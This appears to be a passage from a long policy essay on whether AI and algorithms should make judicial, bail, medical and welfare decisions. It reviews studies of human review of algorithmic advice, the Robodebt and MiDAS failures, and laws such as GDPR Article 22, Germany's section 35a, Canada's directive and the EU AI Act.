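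Legal Cheek's *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge* (2026) reports that Brian Leveson, in his official review of the criminal courts in England, recommended AI for transcripts, translation and summaries of case files, but warned against tools that forecast what people will do because they could be biased. American judges are divided over using AI. In a February 2026 opinion about a Texas election case, three judges of a federal appeals court rebuked a trial judge who had told the Wall Street Journal that he used AI in his work. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the three judges quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

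A judge could also let a model draft the opinion, with the judge still responsible for the result. In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) call this "simulated judgments" and discuss the objections to it. Formally it is decision support, but the parties cannot tell whether the judge read the draft closely before signing it.

### Equal treatment and the right to an answer

The best argument for automating sentencing is that people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should get the same punishment. At present, the punishment depends partly on which judge they get. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) fitted simple models to the past decisions of individual judges. The models that best explained one judge's decisions often made many more errors on another's, which suggests that the judges were following different rules. *The Judge Variable* (2025)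 used a similar method because judges rarely agree to decide identical test cases and tend to take offence at the suggestion that they are inconsistent. Bessis, Wills and colleagues point out in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) that the order in which judges hear the evidence can also affect their decisions.

Kieffaber (2026) argues that an AI judge would be more predictable than any present legal system. Defendants would benefit because they could learn their likely sentence before deciding whether to plead guilty. Sentences would stay predictable only if the court kept the same model and instructions, since a new version could sentence the same crime differently. Using one model for every case would also make its mistakes more widespread and harder to appeal. If one human judge in a hundred gives young men six months too many, about 1% of young men are affected, and their lawyers can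 point to the other 99 judges on appeal. The same mistake in a single model would affect every young man it sentenced, and their lawyers would have no other judges' sentences to use as a comparison.

A court could get much of this equality from an advisory grid, as the federal guidelines suggest. A grid is cheap, its numbers are public, and anyone can recalculate the result by hand. A language model would have to do better than that to be worth using, probably by recognising relevant differences that a grid ignores. But in experiments so far, models have followed rules more reliably than they have made exceptions.

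The argument against automation begins with the defendant's claim to be heard. A federal judge must let him speak before she sentences him and must then give her reasons. Since most defendants plead guilty, this may be the only time he says more than a few words to the judge. He may want to dispute a fact, explain himself or ask for mercy, and he can reasonably expect the person who sends him to prison for years to consider what he said.

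Software can now process such a statement and produce a fluent reply. But Posner, in a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, doubted that the reasons a model gives are what led to its decision. If they aren't, a defendant gains nothing by refuting them. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues more broadly that a legitimate legal interpretation requires more than words on a page, and that supporters of language models have no plausible account of what else it requires.

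Human judges' stated reasons aren't always their real ones either, as Posner says, so sincerity can't be the only difference between a judge and an algorithm. Responsibility seems to explain the difference better. Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." A judge has to face the defendant, can change her mind during a hearing, and answers to higher courts and the public for her decisions.

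Chakravarti (2026) argues in *AI is showing up in court cases* that a program can estimate how much uncertainty there is, but jurors have to ask what kind it is, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence isn't good enough. She also thinks that the fear of hurting an innocent person is part of judging well. That is plausible for a jury deciding guilt, but it is less obvious that the same fear improves the decisions of a judge who rules on bail many times a week.

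The claim to be heard also counts against human hearings in which the judge doesn't really listen. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* proposes measuring judges' indifference to the facts by how well their decisions can be predicted before they hear the case, and tests this on half a million American asylum decisions. If the judge's name and a few details from the form are enough to predict the result, the applicant was barely heard, even though a human decided the case.

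How much a hearing is worth also depends on what the person stands to lose. In *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, the legal commentator David Lat says that when he was about to contest a traffic ticket, he would have accepted an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot". He suggests that courts try this in minor cases if everyone involved consents. Such a pilot would be cheap and its mistakes easy to undo, since the court could refund a driver it had wrongly fined. Consent would mean less in a bail court, where a jailed defendant might agree to anything that got him a quick decision.

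## Does a human reviewer make an automated decision better?

A common compromise is to let the algorithm recommend and have a person decide. For example, a bail judge gets a risk score, or a radiologist gets a program's reading of an X-ray. The hope is that the algorithm will supply the consistency people lack, and the person will notice facts the algorithm doesn't have, like Meehl's broken leg. Whether this works depends on how often the person is right when the two disagree.

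### Experiments on people working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. The meta-analysis expressed the 370 results in standard deviations to compare them, and a positive number means the combination did better.

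| Combination compared with | Which experiments | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | +0.64 |
| The better of the two | All | −0.23 |
| The better of the two | Choosing among set options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two | Creating something, such as a text | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two | People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two | AI better than people | −0.54 |

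AI advice usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than whichever was better alone. Decision roles belong in the third row because they involve choosing from a short list.

The last two rows suggest why. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final choice after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite a study that used the same design for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

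Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. But the results varied widely, and many experiments used students or online workers with little at stake, so the averages are a poor basis for predicting what would happen in any particular court or hospital.

Later trials with language models fit the pattern so far. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave written cases to 50 American physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on nearly 40,000 real visits. A program built on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians who had the program made 16% fewer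 diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

The Nairobi result is good evidence for giving clinicians such a program, although OpenAI has an interest in the result. The study can't show whether the clinicians improved on the program, because no patients were treated by the program alone. Both models are now old, and if newer ones outperform people by more, the pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that human review will lower accuracy more often.

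### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

The largest test of overrides in a public office is *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the Review of Economic Studies, 2025), which covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

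A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than it recommends, which doesn't show how well she predicts misconduct (missing court or being arrested again). The researchers therefore compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, they compared those defendants' misconduct with the misconduct that would have occurred if the court had released the 83% with the lowest risk scores.

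Selective labels make that hard, because some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the low-scoring defendants released against the share released. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate how all of these defendants would have behaved.

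The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random.

The law in this city lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, although they might have had other aims, as in the New York simulation. A judge who showed mercy for other reasons may have acted decently, but she was not following the law. The results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately, and for defendants of different races and ages.

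The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, but they used information that the algorithm lacked differently. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the worse judges put more weight on demographics such as race. The worse judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

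The court couldn't easily let only the best judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably. The better judges had about as much experience as the others and similar politics. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, which is a weak basis for deciding whose discretion to remove.

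### A randomised trial of advice to judges

The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, at first seems to show the opposite. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. In about half of them, chosen at random, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signature, with no money down. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 75% when the judge had. Seeing it did not make the decisions more accurate.

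An earlier analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found some signs that the advice made judges more lenient with women and harsher with men whom the algorithm rated as risky. Both analyses used interim data, and the later one covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The algorithm was harsher than the judge. How much that matters depends on how heavily a needless demand for bail counts relative to a failure to demand it from someone who goes on to commit a new violent crime or miss a court date. For new violent crime, the judge was clearly better if this relative weight was at least 0.35. For missed court dates, the weight had to be at least 1.63, so this test doesn't support the claim in the paper's introduction that the judge had a clear advantage even at equal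 weights. No weight from 1/100 to 100 clearly favoured the algorithm.

The algorithm beat most judges in one study and lost to the judge in the other, but the studies differed in their comparisons as well as their tools and courts. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm's ranking of defendants at the same release rate. The Dane County analysis compared the judge with the algorithm's recommendation, which combines a ranking with a decision threshold that someone chose. That threshold was harsher than the judge's decisions. In the cases where the judge saw no advice, the algorithm would have recommended cash bail in 36.5%, while the judge required it in 25.2%. An algorithm with a harsh threshold could make worse decisions than a judge even if it ranked defendants better, and the county could correct this by moving the threshold.

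### Why extra information doesn't always help

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether extra information helps people work with AI. About 180 professional radiologists read past chest X-rays under four conditions: with an AI program's estimate of the probability of each disease, with the patient's clinical history, with both, and with neither. The program had only the X-ray, so the history gave the radiologists information the program lacked.

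The program was more accurate than about two-thirds of the radiologists. Yet showing the radiologists its predictions alone didn't improve their diagnoses on average, whereas showing them the patient's history did. The predictions improved diagnoses when the program's confidence was high and made them worse when it was low.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's estimate too little weight compared with their own. They also treated it as independent evidence, although both estimates were based on the same image. Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, which makes the odds even, or 50%. The program's estimate is also 50%. If she counts this as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by nine again and gets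 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the program's estimate is based on the same shadow, it adds no new evidence and she should stay near 50%.

Officials can make this mistake with any risk score. A judge who sees a 7 out of 10 and then reads about the defendant's four earlier arrests may think the arrests raise the risk further, even though they are the reason the score is 7.

Extra information is more likely to help when an official has time to collect it and can do more with it than accept or reject a score. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues studied such a case at Georgia State University in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025). In a randomised trial with 1,037 students, half got advisers who used an early-warning algorithm, met with them regularly and reviewed their degree plans. After four years, these students had earned six more credits on average than the other half, and after six years more of them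 had graduated.

The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and what they did at each, such as telling a student to change her schedule or see her instructor. Schechtman and colleagues asked whether these actions were related to how students later fared, even among students who looked the same in the administrative data. If so, the advisers must have known something that no algorithm could have learned from those data. They found this relationship for five types of action, which made up about two-thirds of the advisers' actions. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and personal problems.

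Passing the test doesn't prove that the advisers helped. If they sent students with family problems to tutoring, and the tutoring did nothing, tutoring would still be associated with low grades. The trial as a whole suggests that something helped, but it can't separate the effect of the advisers' judgement from that of the extra meetings. None of the other ten universities in the wider trial had a significant benefit. Advisers also talk to students before acting, whereas the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually decided from a written report before a hearing that took less than five minutes.

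### Over-reliance, neglect and loss of skill

People can also make mistakes by following bad advice. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

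Training in AI may not prevent this. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, Pakistani physicians who had taken a course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from GPT-4o. They scored about 85% when the advice was sound and about 73% when the researchers had planted errors in the advice for half the cases.

People can also make the opposite error and neglect good advice. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human. Because the same person can make both errors, an office can't solve the problem by telling staff to trust the algorithm more or to trust it less. Staff need to tell its good advice from its bad advice, but if they could always do that, they would have little need for the algorithm.

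Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills reviewers need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

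Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) points out that automation removes the routine work through which people learn a job, but still leaves them to handle unusual cases. An office could keep staff in practice by having them decide some ordinary cases without the algorithm, but if the algorithm is better, the office would have to accept more errors in those cases.

### When advice becomes the decision

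A recommendation can also change a decision by changing who gets the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a judge faces less blame for a mistake if she followed a recommendation. If a defendant she released commits a crime, she can point out that the algorithm recommended releasing him.

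Elections seem to have a similar influence. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges could reject the recommendations throughout, but doing so was riskier for them just before the vote.

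Danielsson and Uthemann expect financial authorities to lose control of decisions even without such pressure. In their account, an authority first uses AI only for advice. The advice is good, so officials come to trust and depend on it. They may not understand the system's picture of the economy well enough to check it, and it may present them with one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous. Eventually, the AI is in effect making the decisions, and switching it off seems too dangerous because it does work that nobody else can do.

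Bail is so far a counterexample to this forecast. The mid-Atlantic city had given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, and more than a decade later the judges still rejected over half of the recommendations to detain. But a judge can form her own opinion of a defendant from a short report. An official who has to decide within hours which banks to rescue can't examine every bank's finances herself, so the argument is stronger in her case.

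The legal scholar Ben Green thinks a human reviewer can make matters worse by making a poor system look acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies. He argues that they expect reviewers to notice an algorithm's mistakes and correct its biases, which people mostly can't do. The promise of review still reassures legislators and judges, so agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise face more resistance. If something goes wrong, the official who approved the decision gets the blame, even though other people chose the algorithm and gave her only a few minutes per case.

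The override studies support his first claim for most people, but not for the best tenth of the bail judges. Accuracy trials can't test his second claim, because it is about politics, but it seems to fit *State v. Loomis*, where the court accepted a secret formula partly because the judge was free to disagree with it.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works in tests, and then to submit this evidence to public review. He doesn't think a legal duty to have a person in the loop is enough, but he also doesn't conclude that agencies should remove the reviewer and keep the algorithm. His proposal would slow agencies down, and it would be fairer if they also had to test the unaided officials whom the algorithm might replace.

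### Deferral

An office can use deferral, in which a person reviews only the cases the algorithm is unsure about instead of every case. For example, an algorithm might get 900 of 1,000 decisions right but do much worse on the 200 it is least sure about, so the office would send those 200 to a reviewer.

| Cases | Number | Model right | People right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is sure | 800 | 780 | Not asked |
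| Model is unsure | 200 | 120 | 150 |

If the office sends the 200 cases the model is unsure about to human reviewers, it gets 780 + 150 = 930 decisions right, 30 more than the model alone. In general, the gain is the number of cases sent to reviewers times the difference between their accuracy and the model's on those cases, here 200 × (75% − 60%) = 30. Reviewers can therefore improve the results even if they are less accurate than the model overall.

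For deferral to help here, the model's confidence must be lower on the cases it is more likely to get wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 deferred cases would be a random sample, and the model would have got 180 of them right. If people still got 150 right, the total would fall to 720 + 150 = 870, compared with 900 without deferral. A model can be badly overconfident about cases unlike its training data, so deferral may fail during a regime change, when the office needs it most.

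People also have to do better than the model on the same hard cases. A blurred X-ray may be hard for both a program and a radiologist to read. Staff who see only hard cases may lose their sense of what an ordinary one looks like. Reviewers also need to reach their own conclusions. If the office shows them the model's best guess and they accept it, they will get 120 right and the gain will disappear.

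Nobody reviews the 20 cases in which the model is confident but wrong. The office could have people check a random 5% of the confident decisions, but those 40 cases would contain only one error on average. The total of 930 also weights all errors equally. In bail, the court cannot fill in the table without further assumptions because of selective labels.

The evidence for deferral is promising but limited. Only three of the experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues fixed in advance which parts of a task people and the AI would do. They showed a gain of 0.22 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In 2023 Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues tested a system that learned when to rely on an AI program and when on clinicians. It reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, but they tested it on past British mammograms, not in patient care. Agarwal and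 colleagues concluded from their experiment that, unless radiologists learn to use AI predictions better, hospitals should usually give an X-ray either to an AI program or to a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist with the program's help.

Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best rule of this kind in Dane County. Under the rule they found, the judge would follow the algorithm only when a defendant had high scores for both missed court dates and new crime, plus a warning for violence. The judge would decide alone in all other cases. The improvement they could be sure of was only about four decisions in 1,000.

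### Limiting the number of overrides

An office that keeps a person in charge of every case may still limit how often she can override the automated decision, either because a manager sets a cap or because beds or housing places are limited. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how an official should use a fixed number of overrides over a fixed period. She should override only if the gain in the current case is larger than the value of saving the override for later. That value falls as the period runs out and is lower when she has more overrides left.

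A reviewer with two cases to go and one override left should use it now only if the gain exceeds what she can expect from the last case. Suppose the default is right in half the cases. In one office, overriding a wrong default always gains 5, so the last case is worth 2.5 on average and she should override the first wrong default she sees. In another office, overriding gains 1 in nine out of ten of the cases where the default is wrong, and 41 in the tenth. The last case is still worth 2.5 on average, so she should pass up a gain of 1 and wait. How often she should override depends on whether a few cases gain far more than the rest, and Pokharel and colleagues prove that it never depends on the units in which the office measures gains.

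The researchers compared the theory with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelters or in scarcer transitional housing. No algorithm was in use, so the researchers fitted a simple rule to the caseworkers' usual choices and counted departures from it as overrides. When more people had recently left transitional housing, caseworkers were less likely to choose a shelter for a household that the rule would have placed in transitional housing. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than on other weekdays, perhaps because difficult cases had built up over the weekend. The researchers didn't measure whether the overrides left anyone better off.

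A limit on overrides would have restrained most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but it would also have restrained the few whose overrides helped. A limit works well only if officials can recognise the cases where an override would help most, and most of those judges chose which cases to override no better than chance. A limit also treats similar people differently depending on when they arrive. A household that arrives after its caseworker has used her last override gets the default, even if she knows of a good reason to override it.

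## Which decisions does the law reserve for people, and why?

An office can cap overrides or drop human review only where the law allows it, and the law varies widely between countries. People who want strict limits often cite Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, two systems that wrongly accused benefit claimants of owing money. Both did little more than compare records and apply a few fixed rules, so the opacity of machine learning doesn't explain their failures.

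### Robodebt

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each fortnight's benefit on that fortnight's earnings. According to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the Robodebt royal commission's overview, the Department of Human Services used to compare these reports with employers' figures from the tax office and pick out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't explain the difference, asked the employer for more detailed pay records.

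Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, removed that officer from most cases. The department wrote to tell the recipient to explain the difference online. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then raised a debt for every fortnight in which the average implied a smaller benefit than she had been paid. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters. In the pilots, only about 40% of people had made contact.

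Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights. While unemployed, she claims a benefit that, under rules invented for this example, pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 that fortnight. Her employer reports only her total for the tax year, A$26,000, as the reporting rules allowed.

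| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | 26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 |
| Benefit due | A$600 | A$175 |
| Debt after 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,525 |

Robodebt also added a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to about A$6,078 even though she reported everything correctly. The error usually disadvantages the recipient, because people claim benefits when they are earning least, so their average income for the year is higher than their income while claiming. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* reports that Professor Whiteford, who warned about this in 2017, remembers thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

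The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people, of which the government had collected about A$751 million. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government decided to reduce every debt that relied on averaging to zero. It also repaid what it had wrongly collected. A 2021 settlement added A$112 million. After the royal commission uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, the court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation in June 2026. SBS reports that about 125,000 people will share this money. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the individually assessed payments to start only in mid-2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

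An officer who reviewed each Robodebt case but followed the same averaging rule would have raised the same false debts. Human review would therefore have been only part of the remedy, although in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, and plenty of people were in a position to act on the warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet, and that another misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and let it continue. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* describes a related practice outside Robodebt, in which the agency spread earnings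 across fortnights where the law didn't permit it.

Recipients could appeal, and tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging. But *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) reports that external review corrected only 0.05% of robodebts. Each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the department kept using averaging against everyone else.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the program sent the claimant a questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If a claimant didn't answer, or gave certain answers, the program determined that she had committed fraud, without any official reviewing the case. She had to repay the money plus a penalty of four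 times that amount. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), claimants alleged that the program also spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks of that quarter, a smaller-scale version of Robodebt's mistake.

The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and later reviewed 62,784 findings from the first two years.

| Who made the finding | Findings | Reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
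| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The cases that staff worked on may have been different to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much staff helped. Even with staff involved, nearly half of the findings were wrong. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that claimants could sue for damages, and the state agreed to pay another $20 million.

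In both schemes, the most damaging choice was to treat a person's failure to reply as proof against them. Sending a letter costs an agency almost nothing, but replying may require payslips from five years earlier. Some people also never received the letter.

### The tests in Europe

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public offices mostly need the last exception, so a parliament has to approve the automation first.

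An office could try to avoid the rule by having someone sign whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A bank had refused a customer a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The case was about a private loan, but the same reasoning could apply to a benefits office that nearly always follows a risk score.

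Germany has a narrower test for its own officials. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, an authority may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the official has neither discretion nor any margin of judgement in applying the legal terms. A computer can therefore set a fee from a fixed table, but it can't decide whether to grant a permit that the authority "may" grant. Another section requires the authority to take into account any fact a person reports that matters to her case and that the program would not have picked up, much like Meehl's broken leg.

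The test is clear, but it sorts decisions by their legal form, and a decision without discretion can still depend on facts that are hard to establish. Robodebt was a calculation with no discretion in it. Germany's requirement of a specific law might have stopped a scheme like it, but the ban on automating discretion would not have. (German tax and social security law have separate, looser rules, which mostly ask whether anything in the case calls for an official.)

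The United Kingdom has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. It kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate significant decisions by default, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. They must tell those affected about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A decision counts as automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement in it, so an organisation can't avoid these duties by having someone approve decisions without considering them. The British approach relies on people complaining, but few did in the Robodebt case.

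The EU's AI Act adds duties based on what a system is for. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), which proposes a model for distributing humanitarian aid, notes that the Act's high-risk list includes systems public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits. The list also covers emergency triage, assessments of the risk of reoffending, and tools that help judges apply the law to facts. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand such a system's limits, override it and stop it. It doesn't require a person to approve every decision, although the Act's preamble says that judges should keep the final decision. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

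### Canada, the United States and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, requires federal departments to fill in a questionnaire before they use an automated decision system. The answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls into, based on how much harm it could do.

| Level | Likely effect on people | Who may make the final decision |
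|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person |

This seems a better guide than the German test to where a mistake would do the most harm, and it also covers systems that only advise. But the department fills in its own questionnaire and has an obvious interest in getting a low level.

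Outsiders can't easily check these ratings against practice. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines the 409 systems in Canada's public register of federal AI, released in November 2025. Departments use 86% of them internally. The entries describe what the software can do but give little detail about how much discretion staff have or how they handle uncertain results, which a person would need to know to challenge a decision.

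The United States has no general law like Article 22. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Federal agencies had a year to start testing these systems, assessing their impact, training their operators and providing human oversight. Where appropriate, people harmed by a decision should get a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements. The memorandum doesn't bind courts or states, so it would not have applied to Michigan's use of MiDAS.

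Australia's royal commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. According to IDM, it wanted people to have a clear route to review and a plain-language explanation of how the system works, and independent experts to have access to the rules and algorithms. The Australian Government accepted the recommendation in November 2023, promised in its response to put humans "back at the centre" of services, and consulted on a framework a year later. A 2024 privacy law also requires organisations, from 10 December 2026, to disclose in their privacy policies which significant decisions they make with computer programs. Such disclosure would have done little for people who received Robodebt letters. Publishing the averaging rule might have helped them more, because a welfare lawyer could have quickly spotted the flaw.

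### Someone to answer, and reasons to argue with

These laws are partly meant to ensure that someone answers for a decision. A statute can assign that responsibility formally, as Australian social security law does when it treats a computer's decision as the decision of the department's head, who will never have heard of the person affected. Mustacchi argues that accountability has to start before the final decision. An institution should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limits the reviewers found, whether anyone overruled it, and who took responsibility for using it.

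This is a good standard for courts and benefit offices as well as for the central banks she writes about. Such a record would show who chose the rule, who is usually the person who matters in mass automation. But naming a person doesn't guarantee that they will face consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission didn't refer either official for prosecution, because key admissions they made to it can't be used in a criminal trial.

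People also need reasons so that they can show where a decision went wrong. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of how her data had been used to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a bare claim of trade secrecy would be enough. American judges have sometimes taken a similar view. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a constitutional claim because they had no way to check the scores that a private company's secret formula gave their work.

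A hearing serves a different purpose, which is to let the person supply facts that the office doesn't have. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards, partly because those decisions relied on doctors' written reports. On that reasoning, automation is more harmful when a decision depends on what somebody would say if asked than when documents settle it. Even a short hearing can be useful. In a Swedish student-aid programme that Bednarz and Zalnieriute contrast with Robodebt, case officers explained the income figures and let students correct mistakes immediately.

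### Who may set the weights?

The remaining reason is that people in a democracy expect value weights to come from someone they can vote out, or from someone elected politicians have appointed within limits. German law reflects this by requiring a statute for full automation. When parliament has settled the outcome for every set of facts, the computer only carries out parliament's choice, but any discretion parliament leaves belongs to officials, and a programmer who exercises it does so without authority.

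Most of the laws above don't cover interest-rate decisions, because setting a rate isn't a decision about a particular person. Monetary policy isn't on the AI Act's high-risk list either. The law that sets up each central bank keeps people in charge by giving the votes to members of a committee. Members could obey that law and still vote every time for whatever an algorithm recommended.

Britain already separates part of the value judgement from the choice of interest rate. The Treasury sets the inflation target each year, and the Bank of England's committee chooses the rate to meet it. A legislature could go further by also setting *w*, the weight on output against inflation in the earlier formula, and letting a program choose the rate. Voters would then know more about the trade-off than they do now.

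If politicians set *w*, however, they could raise it before an election to get a rate cut without pressuring any official. Central banks are independent largely because governments are tempted to stimulate the economy at such times. A law could delay any change to *w* until after the next election, which would reduce the temptation but also make it slower to correct a bad weight.

### The case that existing law is enough

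Coglianese and Lai think existing American doctrine does not inherently bar automation, even without a human in the loop. When Congress delegates power, it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has accepted phrases as vague as "public interest, convenience, and necessity". An algorithm's mathematical objective is far more precise. Courts object to delegating public power to private companies because they fear the companies will serve their own interests, but Coglianese and Lai see little risk of this if officials set the objective and supervise the contractor.

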